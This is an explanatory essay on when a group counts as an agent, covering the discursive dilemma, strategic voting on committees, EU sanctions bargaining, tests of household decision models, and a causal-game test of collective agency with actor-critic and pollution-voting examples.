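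Such a group fails the goals standard because it has no goals or representations of its own to act on. Christian List and Philip Pettit give the best-known account of that standard in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. One of their examples of an agent is a robot that scans a table top for bottles lying on their sides. When it detects one, it moves to it and stands it upright, adjusting for the bottle's size, shape and distance. Poor light may mislead it, and it may knock a bottle off the edge, but it usually succeeds in normal conditions.

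*Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen, 2021) describes three kinds of standard that List and Pettit set for a group agent. The group must form mostly true beliefs from the evidence available to it. Its attitudes must be consistent, so it needs some way to correct them when they conflict. And its members must be able to act on its behalf.

In Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023), strangers on a beach see a child in danger in the water and form a human chain to reach her. Like Searle's dancers, they act together. But nothing about the group settles what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff instead. We could only guess what such helpful people might think of. A company or a church, by contrast, has procedures for working out what to do in new situations, which Pettit describes as a plan for making plans.

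### Why a market doesn't qualify

Pettit accepts that a colony of ants or a hive of bees acts for discernible goals, although each insect plays its part more or less mechanically. He doesn't think people could form a group agent that way, because we regard what we do for a group as our own action, for which others can blame us or ask for an excuse. So the members of a human group agent must intentionally play their own parts and accept that others will play theirs. They needn't do so willingly. Someone who takes a factory job to avoid starving still knowingly helps the company to act.

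These conditions exclude a market, however efficient its outcome. John and David may reach an efficient division of pepperoni and anchovies by bartering, but neither has to accept a role in achieving it or even know that it is efficient. Nobody has the authority to speak for the market, so it can't make a promise. It also has no purpose of its own. A market can adapt, but only because its traders pursue their own aims. When a bad olive harvest raises the price, for example, each buyer uses fewer olives to save money. If a tax blocks some trades that would help both sides, traders may look for a way round it if they would profit, but otherwise the gains are lost. The robot, by contrast, tries another approach when it can't reach a bottle because its purpose is to stand the bottle up.

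Pettit says that corporate persons are "made, not born". Common interests aren't enough to make a group an agent, so somebody has to set up procedures. Critics have found this puzzling, because a group that organises itself into an agent seems to have been one already. The puzzle is less serious if individuals do the organising. For example, three people can found a chess club, each for their own reasons, and the club needs no intentions until it has rules.

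The simplest procedure, which Pettit takes from Thomas Hobbes, is to appoint a spokesperson. The members agree to follow the spokesperson's directions when they act for the group. When the spokesperson announces that the group wants something, it becomes the group's aim because the members will now act on it. The announcement can't be wrong about what the group already wanted, because it sets an aim rather than reporting one. The group can then make commitments and keep them.

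Most committees have no Hobbesian spokesperson, and must put together a single voice from their members' votes.

### Two premises and a conclusion

Suppose John, David and Mia sit on a university committee that must decide whether to give a junior academic tenure (a permanent post). All three agree that she should get it if and only if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher. They decide each question by majority vote.

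| Member | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| David | Yes | No | No |
| Mia | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other, because the committee believes that the candidate meets both conditions for tenure and that she shouldn't get it.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found the same pattern in courts with several judges. In one of their cases, a man should get a retrial if the first court used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced him to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and a third accepts neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground. Pettit named the general problem the discursive dilemma.

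In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. When questions are logically connected in this way, no method of combining the members' answers can meet all four of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the method accepts every combination of answers, as long as each member's own answers are complete and consistent.
- Collective rationality: the group's answers are always complete and consistent.
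- Anonymity: all members count equally, so the result stays the same if they exchange their sets of answers.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

The tenure committee shows why, if we take the agreed criteria as fixed. Three claims have exactly two supporters each: she is a good researcher, she is a good teacher, and she should not get tenure. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the committee must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them all is inconsistent. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept that she is neither a good researcher nor a good teacher but should get tenure, which is also inconsistent.

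Like Arrow's theorem, which concerns rankings, this theorem means that a group has to give something up. One option is to let it leave some questions unanswered. If there are k connected propositions and the group accepts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support, its views will always be consistent. Fewer than 1/k of the members reject each accepted proposition, so there are fewer rejections in total than members. At least one member therefore accepts every proposition that the group does, and that member's views are consistent. With three propositions, the group needs more than two-thirds support, which for John, David and Mia means unanimity. They don't all agree on any answer in the table, so the committee would have no view about the candidate. List and Pettit dismiss this solution because groups would too often fail to decide.

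List and Pettit also don't want to rely on the members' answers falling into a convenient pattern. If we can line up the members in a single order so that, for every proposition, supporters stand on one side and opponents on the other, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle. But even a panel of like-minded experts who have talked things through may not line up like this. Giving some members more weight than others would also work, but List and Pettit think this is undemocratic and wastes what the other members know.

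### A conclusion that nobody accepts

This leaves systematicity, which List and Pettit would relax by letting the group settle some questions based on its answers to related questions, even if most members disagree with the result.

With a premise-based procedure, the committee votes on research and teaching and works out the answer on tenure from those votes. The candidate gets tenure, although two of the three members think she shouldn't. With a conclusion-based procedure, the members vote directly on tenure and she doesn't get it. The committee then has to make its views on her research and teaching consistent with that decision. It could reject either or both, so it needs a further rule to choose among the three options. Adopting the consistent set of answers that departs least from what the members said doesn't settle the matter here, because John's, David's and Mia's own sets tie, each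 differing from the other members' answers in a total of four places.

List and Pettit find the premise-based procedure the most like reasoning, because the committee draws its conclusion from its reasons. A conclusion-based committee that turned the candidate down might have to justify its decision by inventing a fault that most of its members don't see in her. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that any group that avows purposes will run into the dilemma, and must resolve it by imposing the discipline of reason on the group as a whole. For example, the committee might tell the candidate in spring that her research is good enough, and in summer that her teaching is. If it then refused her tenure in autumn, nobody could rely on what it said. Each member might have been consistent throughout, but that wouldn't help the candidate, because she has to deal with the committee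 as a whole.

The premise-based procedure can even produce a decision that every member opposes. Suppose tenure also requires being a good colleague. John thinks the candidate fails only this new condition, David thinks she fails only on teaching, and Mia thinks she fails only on research. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the procedure gives her tenure.

Realists about group agents, who think that some groups have attitudes of their own, take this as strong evidence for their view. We can't find out what the committee will conclude just by asking what its members conclude. Two committees whose members have the same opinions can reach opposite decisions if one is premise-based and the other conclusion-based. List and Pettit therefore speak of a "surprising degree of autonomy" in group agents. Here they rely on a version of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's predictive standard,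 so they claim only that we explain and predict more by treating a committee as an agent, not that it has anything besides its members and their organisation.

The members' votes and the rule together still fully determine the result, but a realist can accept this. The details of John's brain presumably determine what he orders, yet we explain his order by saying he likes pepperoni.

If each of the three committee members prefers that the candidate not get tenure, granting it makes all of them worse off, so it is not a Pareto-improving step. The unanimity rule would have prevented it. A group that always follows its own reasons may therefore have to take steps that none of its members wants, like the friends in Sugden's example who leave the wine bar for a pub.

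### Members who see it coming

Moen argues that real members would not let this happen. In the original committee, which has two conditions for tenure, David opposes tenure and knows that the premise-based procedure will grant it. If he cares most about the outcome, he can say that the candidate is a poor researcher, although he believes she is a good one. The vote on research then goes two to one against her, and she doesn't get tenure. Mia could achieve the same by lying about the teaching. If both of them lie, neither condition has majority support.

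When members care most about the outcome, the conclusion-based procedure also leads to a refusal, because David and Mia can vote honestly against tenure. So the choice of procedure makes no difference to whether the candidate gets tenure. Moen concludes that the decision depends on what the members want, and that the procedure that was supposed to give the committee a mind of its own does not help explain it.

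He makes a similar argument about members who care most about the reasons. Under the premise-based procedure they vote honestly, and the committee grants tenure. Under the conclusion-based procedure, he says, David and Mia will vote for tenure against their own opinion, so that the committee endorses the candidate's research and teaching. This is less convincing, because David thinks she is a poor teacher. If the committee grants tenure, it agrees with him about her research but not her teaching. If it would otherwise refuse tenure because of her teaching, it would agree with him on everything, and he would have no reason to lie. David's incentive therefore depends on the further rule that such a committee needs for adjusting its premises.

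Moen's stronger case is therefore the one about outcomes, and it affects the premise-based procedure, on which the realists rely most. It also suggests that a group's beliefs could become less accurate. Suppose three members of a political party must decide whether to support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. They agree to do so if emissions cause global warming, cuts won't harm the economy, and cuts won't intolerably restrict people's liberty. All three believe that emissions cause warming. One member also accepts the other two conditions, another thinks cuts would harm the economy, and the third thinks they would restrict liberty too much. If everyone votes honestly, each disputed condition passes by two to one, and the party must support the cuts. Either of the two members who oppose the cuts could prevent this by lying about one condition, but if they don't know how the others will vote,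 it is safest for both to vote against all three. The party then officially denies that emissions cause global warming, even though every member believes they do.

A person can also hold a false belief, but we usually explain it by misleading evidence or the difficulty of finding out more. Here the evidence was easy to get, and all the members had it. Moen thinks we can understand the party's mistake only by looking at its members' motives, and that doing so means we no longer treat the party as an agent. That conclusion may not follow, because people also deny things they know when the truth is inconvenient, and we still treat them as agents. But Moen could reply that members can misinform a party in order to change what it does, and that a person's eyes don't do this.

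List and Pettit discuss two remedies for strategic voting. The first is to choose a procedure that suits what the group's members care about, so that they have no incentive to lie. If they all care most about the reasons, for example, the group could use the premise-based procedure. Moen answers that the result would still reflect the members' preferences. The second remedy is to change what members care about, ideally so that they want to vote honestly. Choosing a procedure isn't enough by itself, because Franz Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that a method which handles every combination of consistent answers, always gives complete and consistent results, and responds to the votes can rule out every opportunity for successful misreporting only if one member is a dictator.

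List and Pettit suggest removing the desire to vote strategically, rather than the opportunity, by building a culture in which members approve of honest votes and disapprove of strategic ones. This works only if members know each other's real opinions, want each other's approval, and get it for being honest. Moen doubts the last condition in particular. David and Mia both wanted to stop the appointment, so it is hard to see who on the committee, apart from John, would disapprove of a strategic vote. List and Pettit admit that they have difficulty seeing how to give people the right preferences.

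The dispute therefore depends partly on how often people vote honestly when doing so prevents the outcome they want. A judge who must publish her reasons and accept them as precedents has more to lose by lying than David does in a secret ballot. Moen shows that a premise-based procedure doesn't guarantee an independent group mind, but not that members always care most about outcomes.

Pettit's later work also suggests an answer that doesn't depend on honesty. In *Five elements of group agency*, what members authorise their spokesperson to say becomes the group's view, even if they go along with the group for wages or out of fear. On that account, once the committee has declared the candidate a poor researcher, this is its view whatever David's motive was, and it may have to reject her next grant application for the same reason. The drawback is that we can no longer infer much about the evidence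 from the committee's attitudes, as List and Pettit's standard for beliefs was meant to ensure we could. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, allows that talk of group agents can be a useful fiction but maintains that the real agents are individuals.

### Joint action without a group mind

The philosophers Michael Bratman and Kirk Ludwig explain group action entirely by the members' intentions. On Bratman's account, the people on the beach share an intention to rescue the child if each intends that they do it together, each intends to do it partly through the others' intentions and with compatible plans, and all of this is common knowledge among them. The shared intention consists of these connected attitudes and doesn't require a separate group mind.

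Ludwig starts from sentences like "John and David carried the piano upstairs", which seem to describe something done by a pair. He takes this one to mean that each man, and nobody else, helped bring about a single event, the piano's going upstairs. People can also do things together unintentionally, as drivers do when they cause a traffic jam. For Ludwig, the only agents in either case are individuals. We can still talk about what groups do, as long as we treat it as a manner of speaking.

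This works well for the beach rescue, and Pettit agrees that the rescuers are not a group agent. The disagreement is about lasting organisations. Pettit's plan for making plans might just be another plan that the members share. John, David and Mia could all intend to decide tenure cases by voting on the conditions, which would explain why the committee follows its reasons to a conclusion that most members reject.

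Shared intentions are harder to find in a large institution, where many people have no opinion about its aims. The graduate student who works on rockets for his career doesn't intend that the United States win the space race. Pettit's account requires only that he acquiesce. Ludwig can say that people accept roles that make a president's signature count as an act of the country, and that the student's role doesn't require him to share the aim. The two accounts then describe much the same facts. List and Pettit agree that a group consists only of organised individuals, so the remaining dispute is whether we lose an explanation if we mention only the individuals.

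### What the EU wanted in June 2022

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet, takes most of its foreign policy decisions by unanimity. Each of the 27 governments can veto such a decision, much as John and David can, but abstaining doesn't block it. A government that formally declares its abstention needn't apply the decision, but accepts that the decision commits the EU.

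On 4 May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed a phased ban on all Russian oil, with extra time for Hungary and Slovakia. Hungary, which has no coast and got much of its oil from Russia by pipeline, refused. At the end of the month, the EU's leaders agreed to exempt pipeline crude temporarily. Hungary then objected to sanctions on Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, and the other governments took him off the list. On 3 June the Council adopted the package, which banned seaborne crude after six months and refined products after eight.

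The claim that "the EU wants to stop buying Russian oil" was false if it means that every government preferred a complete ban to the status quo. It is more plausible that every government preferred the final package to none. But the absence of a veto doesn't prove this, because a government may give in when it is tired of being isolated or needs the others' goodwill on another matter. If we count all such motives as preferences for the package, every decision without a veto is a Pareto improvement by definition, and we learn nothing about the sanctions by calling them one.

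Concessions make the package a poor guide to what anyone wanted. A side payment is a benefit, unrelated to the matter under discussion, that a member gets in return for its consent. Dropping Kirill comes close to one, since his travel and bank accounts had nothing to do with Hungary's oil supply. The pipeline exemption changed the ban itself, but it was also worth money to Hungary because Russian crude was selling for much less than other oil. As with the neighbours and their gardens, the other governments could not easily tell how far Hungary needed these concessions and how far it was holding out for a better deal. An observer who inferred the EU's goals from the text of the decision might wrongly conclude that it wanted less Russian oil but preferred delivery by pipeline.

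A Moen-style explanation fits this case well. Most governments wanted a complete ban, one refused, and they bargained. On this explanation, "the EU wants" is shorthand for the result of the bargaining, and we should study the governments to predict the next package.

The realist's best evidence comes from the context of the decision. The Council had adopted five sanctions packages since February, with the declared purpose of weakening Russia's ability to pay for the war, and had changed its methods along the way. Officials in every member state, including Hungary, had to apply the ban on seaborne oil whatever they thought of it. The leaders also committed to revisiting the pipeline exemption as soon as possible. This looks like an organisation that pursues a purpose by whatever means are available. In this sense, the EU could want to stop buying Russian oil even though one member didn't,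 just as the committee could favour a candidate whom most of its members opposed.

If the purpose governed the Council's decisions, the exemption should have shrunk as the countries that used it found other supplies. If bargaining did, the exemption should have lasted as long as a government with a veto gained from it. In 2025 the Czech Republic, which had also relied on the pipeline, stopped using Russian oil, while Hungary still imported it under the exemption. This favours the bargaining explanation on this point, though Hungary maintained that it had no adequate alternative.

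The veto also limits how firmly the EU can commit itself. The economic sanctions ran for six months at a time, and the governments had to renew them unanimously. A veto on new sanctions preserves the status quo, but at renewal a single veto can end a policy that the other 26 governments want to keep. An institution can still have goals if it must renew them every six months, but any member can demand another concession each time in return for its vote.

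Sometimes a government won't give way at all. In February 2024, Hungary declined to join a call for an immediate humanitarian pause in Gaza, so the other 26 EU governments made the call without it. Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, presented it as the position of 26 member states. Under the EU's rules, he couldn't present it as the EU's position, even though nearly all its governments supported it.

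## How can the claim that a group acts as one agent be tested?

The EU adopts only a few sanctions packages a year, each in different circumstances, so nobody can check what it would have done if one government had wanted something else. Households are easier to test because there are millions of them, they shop every week, and governments sometimes change how much of a couple's money goes to each spouse. Economists have used such changes to test two models of how a household decides.

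The unitary model treats a household as one person with one utility function and one budget. Paul Samuelson suggested in 1956 that a family might agree on a common ranking, and Gary Becker later gave another reason why it might behave as if it had one. Suppose the head of a family cares about every member and already gives each of them money. If $10 of his income goes to his son instead, he can cut the son's allowance by $10, and everyone buys the same things as before.

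The collective model, which Pierre-André Chiappori proposed in 1988, assumes only that the members reach an efficient outcome, however they decide. The household then maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but the weights can change with anything that affects the members' bargaining power, such as their wages or their rights after a divorce. If the weights never changed, the household would have one utility function and the two models would make the same predictions.

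### What the two models predict

The best-known prediction of the unitary model is income pooling, which means that a household's spending depends on its total income and not on who receives it. John and David don't pool their income, because they spend more on pepperoni when John receives a larger share of the total.

Their division of the toppings is efficient whatever John's share, so a failure of income pooling is evidence against a single utility function but not against the collective model. To test the collective model, we need at least two things that affect the members' bargaining power. Suppose the pair also buys olives. A small shift in earnings from David to John raises spending on pepperoni by $4 and on olives by $2, and cuts spending on anchovies by $6. A new law then gives John a stronger claim to their flat if they separate. In the collective model, the shift in earnings and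 the law affect what the pair buys only through John's weight. So if the law raises spending on pepperoni by $2, half as much as the shift in earnings did, it must also raise spending on olives by $1 and cut spending on anchovies by $3. If spending on pepperoni rose by $2 but spending on olives and anchovies each fell by $1, no change in one weight could explain both the law's effects and those of the shift in earnings.

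Responses to price changes provide another test. When pepperoni becomes more expensive, a shopper changes what he buys partly because he can afford less. Economists remove this effect by working out what he would buy if he also got just enough extra money to afford what he bought before. If he maximises one utility function, the remaining responses are symmetrical. For example, if a small rise in the price of pepperoni makes him buy 3 grams more anchovies, the same rise in the price of anchovies makes him buy 3 grams more pepperoni.

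In a couple, a price can also change the weights. If David sells pepperoni for a living, for example, a higher pepperoni price might strengthen his position at home, so that the couple buys 5 grams more anchovies instead of 3. The price responses are then no longer symmetrical. But with two members, only the ratio of their weights matters, so every price that changes this ratio must thereby shift their purchases in the same direction or the exact opposite one. The household's price responses therefore form a symmetric matrix plus a matrix of rank one. With n members, the rank of the extra matrix can be as high as n − 1, so a rank of two would be evidence of at least three decision-makers. Symmetry can fail only if the couple buys at least three goods, and the weaker condition, symmetry plus a rank-one matrix, can fail only if they buy at least five.

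### Couples and singles in Canada

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, applied these tests to surveys of household spending in Canada. They compared couples with people living alone, which helps explain a failed test. If single people's responses had also lacked symmetry, the problem might have been in the theory of individual choice or in the equations used to estimate demand.

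The single people passed the symmetry test, but the couples failed both that test and the test of income pooling. The data didn't reject any of the conditions of the collective model, including the one on rank. So the couples did not spend as if they had a single utility function, but they may well have spent like two people who reach efficient agreements.

The evidence for efficiency is weaker than the evidence against a single utility function. The collective model allows more patterns of spending, so it is harder to reject, and noisy data can hide real inefficiency. A spending survey also covers only part of a couple's life, and a couple who divide their spending efficiently might still waste time arguing about chores. However, researchers who tested households in France and Taiwan also rejected a single utility function but did not reject efficiency.

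### Paying the mother instead of the father

Comparing couples with different earnings can't alone show that earning more gives a spouse more say over spending. Women who earn more may spend more on clothes because wanting more clothes led them to take more paid work. To test the claim, we would need to move money from one spouse to the other for reasons unrelated to what they wanted to buy.

The British government did roughly this in the late 1970s, when it replaced a tax allowance that had mostly raised fathers' take-home pay with a child benefit paid to mothers. *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) compares families' clothing purchases before and after the change, because the national expenditure survey recorded men's, women's and children's clothes separately. If couples pooled their income, the change of recipient should have made no difference.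 Instead, spending on women's and children's clothes rose relative to spending on men's.

The reform also replaced a tax allowance with a cash payment. Parents might feel that they should spend cash called child benefit on their children. This could explain the change in spending on children's clothes, but it less easily explains why mothers would buy more for themselves. Changes in fashion or prices could also have affected spending, but records for individual households show no similar shift among married couples without children.

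The result is evidence against a single utility function but provides little evidence about efficiency, since a couple can divide its money efficiently before and after such a change. It also suggests that these couples weren't treating last year's shopping as a status quo that either spouse could defend with a veto. They could still have afforded the old pattern of spending by pooling their money, and fathers would have had a reason to insist on it. If the couples were efficient throughout, they moved along the Pareto frontier to a point that was better for mothers and worse for fathers.

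Economists have since turned from testing whether spouses pool their money to measuring how unequally they share it. *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025), for example, uses spending on clothing to estimate women's share of what the adults in a household consume. In the simplest version, suppose men and women each spend 5% of their own share on clothes. If a couple spends $30 on his clothes and $50 on hers, his share must be $600 and hers $1,000, or 62.5% of the total. This estimate shows how the couple divides its consumption, but not whether they could have made both of them better off.

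### Two plots of millet

Farming gives a more direct test of efficiency. In many African households, husbands and wives control separate plots and often grow the same crop on them. In *Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household*, Udry (1995) used these plots to look for gains that households had missed.

Suppose a couple has two identical plots, and the number of sacks of millet each plot yields is the square root of the hours of work it gets. If his plot gets 64 hours and hers gets 36, he harvests 8 sacks and she harvests 6. With 50 hours on each plot, they would each harvest about 7.07 sacks, for a total of 14.14 instead of 14. If she then gave him one sack, he would have 8.07 and she would have 6.07, so both would gain.

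This argument holds however much weight the household gives to each spouse's welfare. Even a household that cared only about the husband should work both plots equally and then give him more of the millet. So if similar plots with the same crop get different amounts of work in the same year, and the only relevant difference is who controls them, the household isn't efficient. It can't be maximising one utility function either, since a single owner of both plots would also want the larger harvest.

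Udry had records for 150 households in six villages in Burkina Faso. Interviewers visited about every ten days over the three farming seasons from 1981 to 1983 and recorded the work, materials and harvest on each plot, which gave him usable data on 4,655 plots. In more than half of the yearly household records, the head of the household and at least one of his wives grew the same crop on different plots. Udry compared plots only if they belonged to the same household and grew the same crop in the same year, and he allowed for differences in size and quality.

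Yields were about 30% lower on the plots that women controlled, because men's plots got more labour and fertiliser per acre. Udry estimated that the households lost about 6% of their output this way. The loss is smaller than the gap in yields because moving labour from a man's plot to a woman's would also reduce his harvest. But 6% was a large loss for farmers whose average income was less than $100 a year.

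This is surprising, because spouses expect to live together for years and can usually see what the other is doing, so they seem well placed to make efficient agreements. One possible explanation is that they can't enforce the exchange. In the example, the husband has to work on his wife's plot months before he receives the sack, and Udry notes that rights to the harvest are often ambiguous and disputed. Udry also points out that domestic violence is strong evidence against efficiency, at least if both spouses know all the relevant facts, because an agreement could have benefited the same people without the harm.

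Women's plots could be worse in ways that the records miss. Nikiema and Bitibale (2024), in *Gender Gap in Agricultural Productivity and Differences in Crop Choice*, still describe it as unresolved whether observed or unobserved factors explain the gap between men's and women's productivity. Later evidence from rural Burkina Faso also suggests that nuclear-family households share out labour and materials almost efficiently, while extended families don't. This may be because closer relatives care more about each other and so have less need to enforce promises.

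| Evidence | One utility function | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by single people in Canada | Not rejected | Not at issue with one person |
| Spending by couples in Canada | Rejected | Not rejected |
| Clothing after the British child benefit reform | Rejected | Not tested |
| Farm plots in Burkina Faso | Rejected | Rejected |

### Replacing the members with one decision-maker

A household with shifting weights could still count as an agent by the predictive standard, which requires only that treating a group as rational and goal-directed predicts its behaviour. The child benefit reform is a good example of the relevant evidence because it shows how households respond when somebody changes their circumstances. Jørgensen and colleagues call such a change an intervention, and ask whether a simpler model with one decision-maker predicts correctly both before and after interventions.

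The test begins with a causal game, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable is a decision, a chance event or a payoff, and has a mechanism that determines how it responds to its causes. A decision's mechanism is the decision-maker's policy. For example, John's policy might be to order anchovy if it costs less than $8 and pepperoni otherwise. The price on a given evening is an ordinary variable, and its mechanism is the way the pizzeria sets prices.

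John counts as an agent if there is a utility function for which his policy is rational whatever the other mechanisms are. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly take "rational" to mean that the policy is a best response, so no other policy would give him a higher expected utility with everything else held fixed. If John is an agent and the pizzeria changes how it sets prices, he will change his policy when a different one would suit his goals better.

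The next step is to build a second, simpler model of the same situation, with one decision-maker in place of the group. A mapping between the two models matches their variables and translates the variables' values and any interventions on them.

We can then work out the effect of an intervention in two ways. We can make the change in the detailed model, let the members adjust, and translate the result, or we can translate the change first and let the single decision-maker adjust. The simple model is a valid abstraction if both methods give the same possible outcomes, with the same probabilities, for every intervention the dictionary covers. If the single decision-maker is also an agent, we have found a collective agent.

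The child benefit reform shows how this can fail. Suppose the simple model of a household contains only its total income. Paying $20 to the father and paying $20 to the mother both translate into an extra $20 for the household, so the single decision-maker buys the same clothes either way. Real couples bought different clothes depending on which parent was paid, so this model isn't a valid abstraction of them.

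### An actor and a critic

A pair of programs can pass this test even if neither has the goal that the pair appears to have. One example is the actor-critic system, a common machine learning design in which programs learn from rewards. The actor chooses an action, which affects the state of the world, and the state affects the reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest prediction, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately, so neither has the goal of getting the reward.

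Suppose the chance of a reward is 20% in a bad state and 90% in a good one. Action 0 leads to the good state 30% of the time, and action 1 does so 60% of the time. The critic's most accurate prediction for action 0 is

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41,

and for action 1 it is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62. The actor therefore chooses action 1.

Suppose an engineer swaps the rewards, so that the formerly good state brings a reward only 20% of the time and the other state 90% of the time. The predictions become 0.69 for action 0 and 0.48 for action 1, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent maximising reward would have made the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this is true for any such probabilities, so we can treat the pair as one reward-maximising agent.

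The simple model explains why the whole system seems to have a reason to influence the state, since its single agent can get more reward by reaching better states. When the actor and critic are modelled separately, a standard reading of these diagrams suggests that neither program has such a reason, because the actor's payoff is the critic's prediction for its action, which doesn't depend on the state that follows.

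The proof assumes that the critic always makes the best possible predictions. During training, a critic makes mistakes, and the actor may follow its errors instead of the reward. The dictionary also leaves out interventions on the critic. If the engineer replaced the critic with one that always scored action 0 higher, the actor would choose action 0 however little reward it brought, and the single-agent model's prediction would be wrong.

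### Fixed policies and shared goals

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can rule out collective agency. Suppose every member of a group has a fixed policy, which stays the same however the other mechanisms change. Suppose also that every intervention in the simple model corresponds to one in the detailed model, and that the translation between the models keeps distinct any two situations the group might face. Then the group's way of acting is the same in all circumstances, so the group is at most a trivial agent.

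In a row of traffic lights, each light might turn green when its sensor detects three waiting cars. The lights respond to traffic and may keep it moving. But if a bridge closure makes this rule cause a jam, each light will still follow it. Nothing about the row as a whole changes when the rule stops working, so we have no reason to say that the row was aiming to keep traffic moving.

The proof follows the same reasoning. For any two circumstances in the simple model, some intervention on the detailed model produces each one. The members have the same policies in both, so they respond to any given observation in the same way. The translation preserves this, so the group's policy is also the same in both. Since this holds for any two circumstances, the group's policy never changes.

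The condition on translation is needed because a crude description can make fixed policies appear to change. Suppose each commuter in a town takes the bus when it rains and stays at home when it snows. A model that records only "bad weather" would show the town taking the bus more often in a rainy winter than in a snowy one, so the town would seem to have changed its response to bad weather even though every commuter's policy stayed the same.

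A school of fish that turns by fixed reflexes would also fail the test, even if it avoided predators well. It might pass if the model included evolution, since different predators would in time produce different reflexes. So whether a group is an agent can depend on which mechanisms the model includes and what period it covers.

Sharing a goal isn't enough to make a group an agent either. In the researchers' Hi-Lo example, John and David's choice between two pizzerias, both men always get the same payoff. If each man goes where the other is going, they may both end up at the better pizzeria or both at the worse one. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the better one. The detailed model therefore has two possible outcomes and the simple model has only one, so the pair isn't a collective agent.

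The result changes if each man chooses as if he were moving first and the other would see his choice and adapt to it. Each then goes to the better pizzeria, so the two models have the same outcome and the pair counts as one agent with the same utility function as before. Collective agency can therefore depend on how the members reason as well as on what they want. When experimenters put people in this position, nearly everybody chooses the better option, so real pairs may pass the test even though perfect best-responders fail it.

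### Five countries vote on pollution

To measure how closely a group resembles an agent, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. The smallest had 99 citizens and the largest had 412. Each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is his own country's pollution and Q is the world total. He benefits from his country's pollution, though less and less as it increases, and suffers from the total. The numbers a, b and d differ from person to person. The interventions reduced citizens' values of a by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign against pollution might.

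In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². If every country makes its best response to the others, its pollution is

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

The ratio A/B measures how much a country wants to pollute, and D/B measures how far it cuts back when the world total rises. The researchers estimated D/B by changing preferences only in the other countries and watching how each country responded. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of interventions to predict each country's A/B from the interventions on all 1,000 citizens, and tested it on 500 new sets.

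They compared three voting rules:

- Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, or VCG, citizens report their utility functions and the country chooses the level of pollution with the highest total reported utility. Payments give everyone a reason to be honest, usually by charging each citizen for any loss that his report causes the others.
- Under median voting, citizens vote for a level of pollution, and the country adopts the one in the middle when the votes are in order of size.
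- Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn by lot decides for the country.

The baseline prediction was that pollution would stay as it was before the interventions or, for the random dictator, at its average. The table shows the average error, summed over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
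| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

If every citizen had the average values of a, b and d, the five countries would together produce about 8.3 units of pollution under VCG.

VCG succeeds partly because the citizens' utility functions add up to a function of the same form, in which A is the sum of their values of a, and likewise for B and D. Each country under VCG is therefore exactly the agent that the simple model describes, and the remaining error comes from the neural network. Median voting doesn't guarantee this, because a tax can change which citizen is the median voter, and the new one may respond to world pollution differently from the old one. The low error under median voting suggests that this didn't matter much for these voters.

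Under a random dictator, the country always does what one rational person wants, so after any single draw it behaves like an agent. But the next draw may produce a dictator with different preferences, and the neural network has no information about who was drawn. The error also compares one predicted number with one result, so it would be large even if the model assigned the right probability to every outcome. The formal definition compares those probabilities, so it is a fairer standard for a country that decides by lot.

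### Goals that fit any behaviour

These percentages need some care, because the simple model is very flexible. If we rearrange the equation for a country's pollution, we get

A/B = 2q + 2(D/B)Q.

Given a value for D/B, we can choose values of A/B that reproduce any five levels of pollution. In the neural network, a tax in one country can also change what another country appears to want. So the low error under median voting shows that a network can learn how pollution depends on the taxes, but a network that doesn't treat countries as agents might have learned it just as well. The baseline can't settle whether it would have, because the baseline ignores the taxes.

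A harder test would allow each country's A/B to depend only on what happens to its own citizens. The model would then have to predict how a country responds to a tax abroad while holding that country's goals fixed. The VCG countries would pass, because their values of A and B depend only on their own citizens.

The voters are also much simpler than real ones. Every citizen's utility function has the same form, which the simple model also uses, and the simulation assumes that the countries reach an equilibrium. The researchers assume that the interventions leave D/B unchanged, which they can prove only for VCG. They present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism. It shows that a voting rule can affect how closely a country resembles an agent, but it doesn't measure how closely any actual country does.

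More generally, anything can look rational if we are free to choose its goals afterwards. Requiring an agent to be non-trivial rules out the stone with a constant utility function, but it doesn't rule out empty goals. Suppose a diner adopts a new policy at random whenever the pizzeria changes how it sets its prices. If we assign him a constant utility function, every policy is a best response, and his policy changes with the circumstances. He therefore meets the formal definition of a non-trivial agent, although we can't use his supposed goal to predict what he will order.

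Explanations that rely on changing goals can be just as empty. We could rescue the unitary model of the household by assuming that the household acquires a taste for women's clothes whenever the mother receives the child benefit. The model would then never fail the test, but our only evidence for this taste would be the clothing purchases it was supposed to explain. The tests on Canadian couples were more convincing because economists had worked out beforehand which spending patterns each model ruled out.

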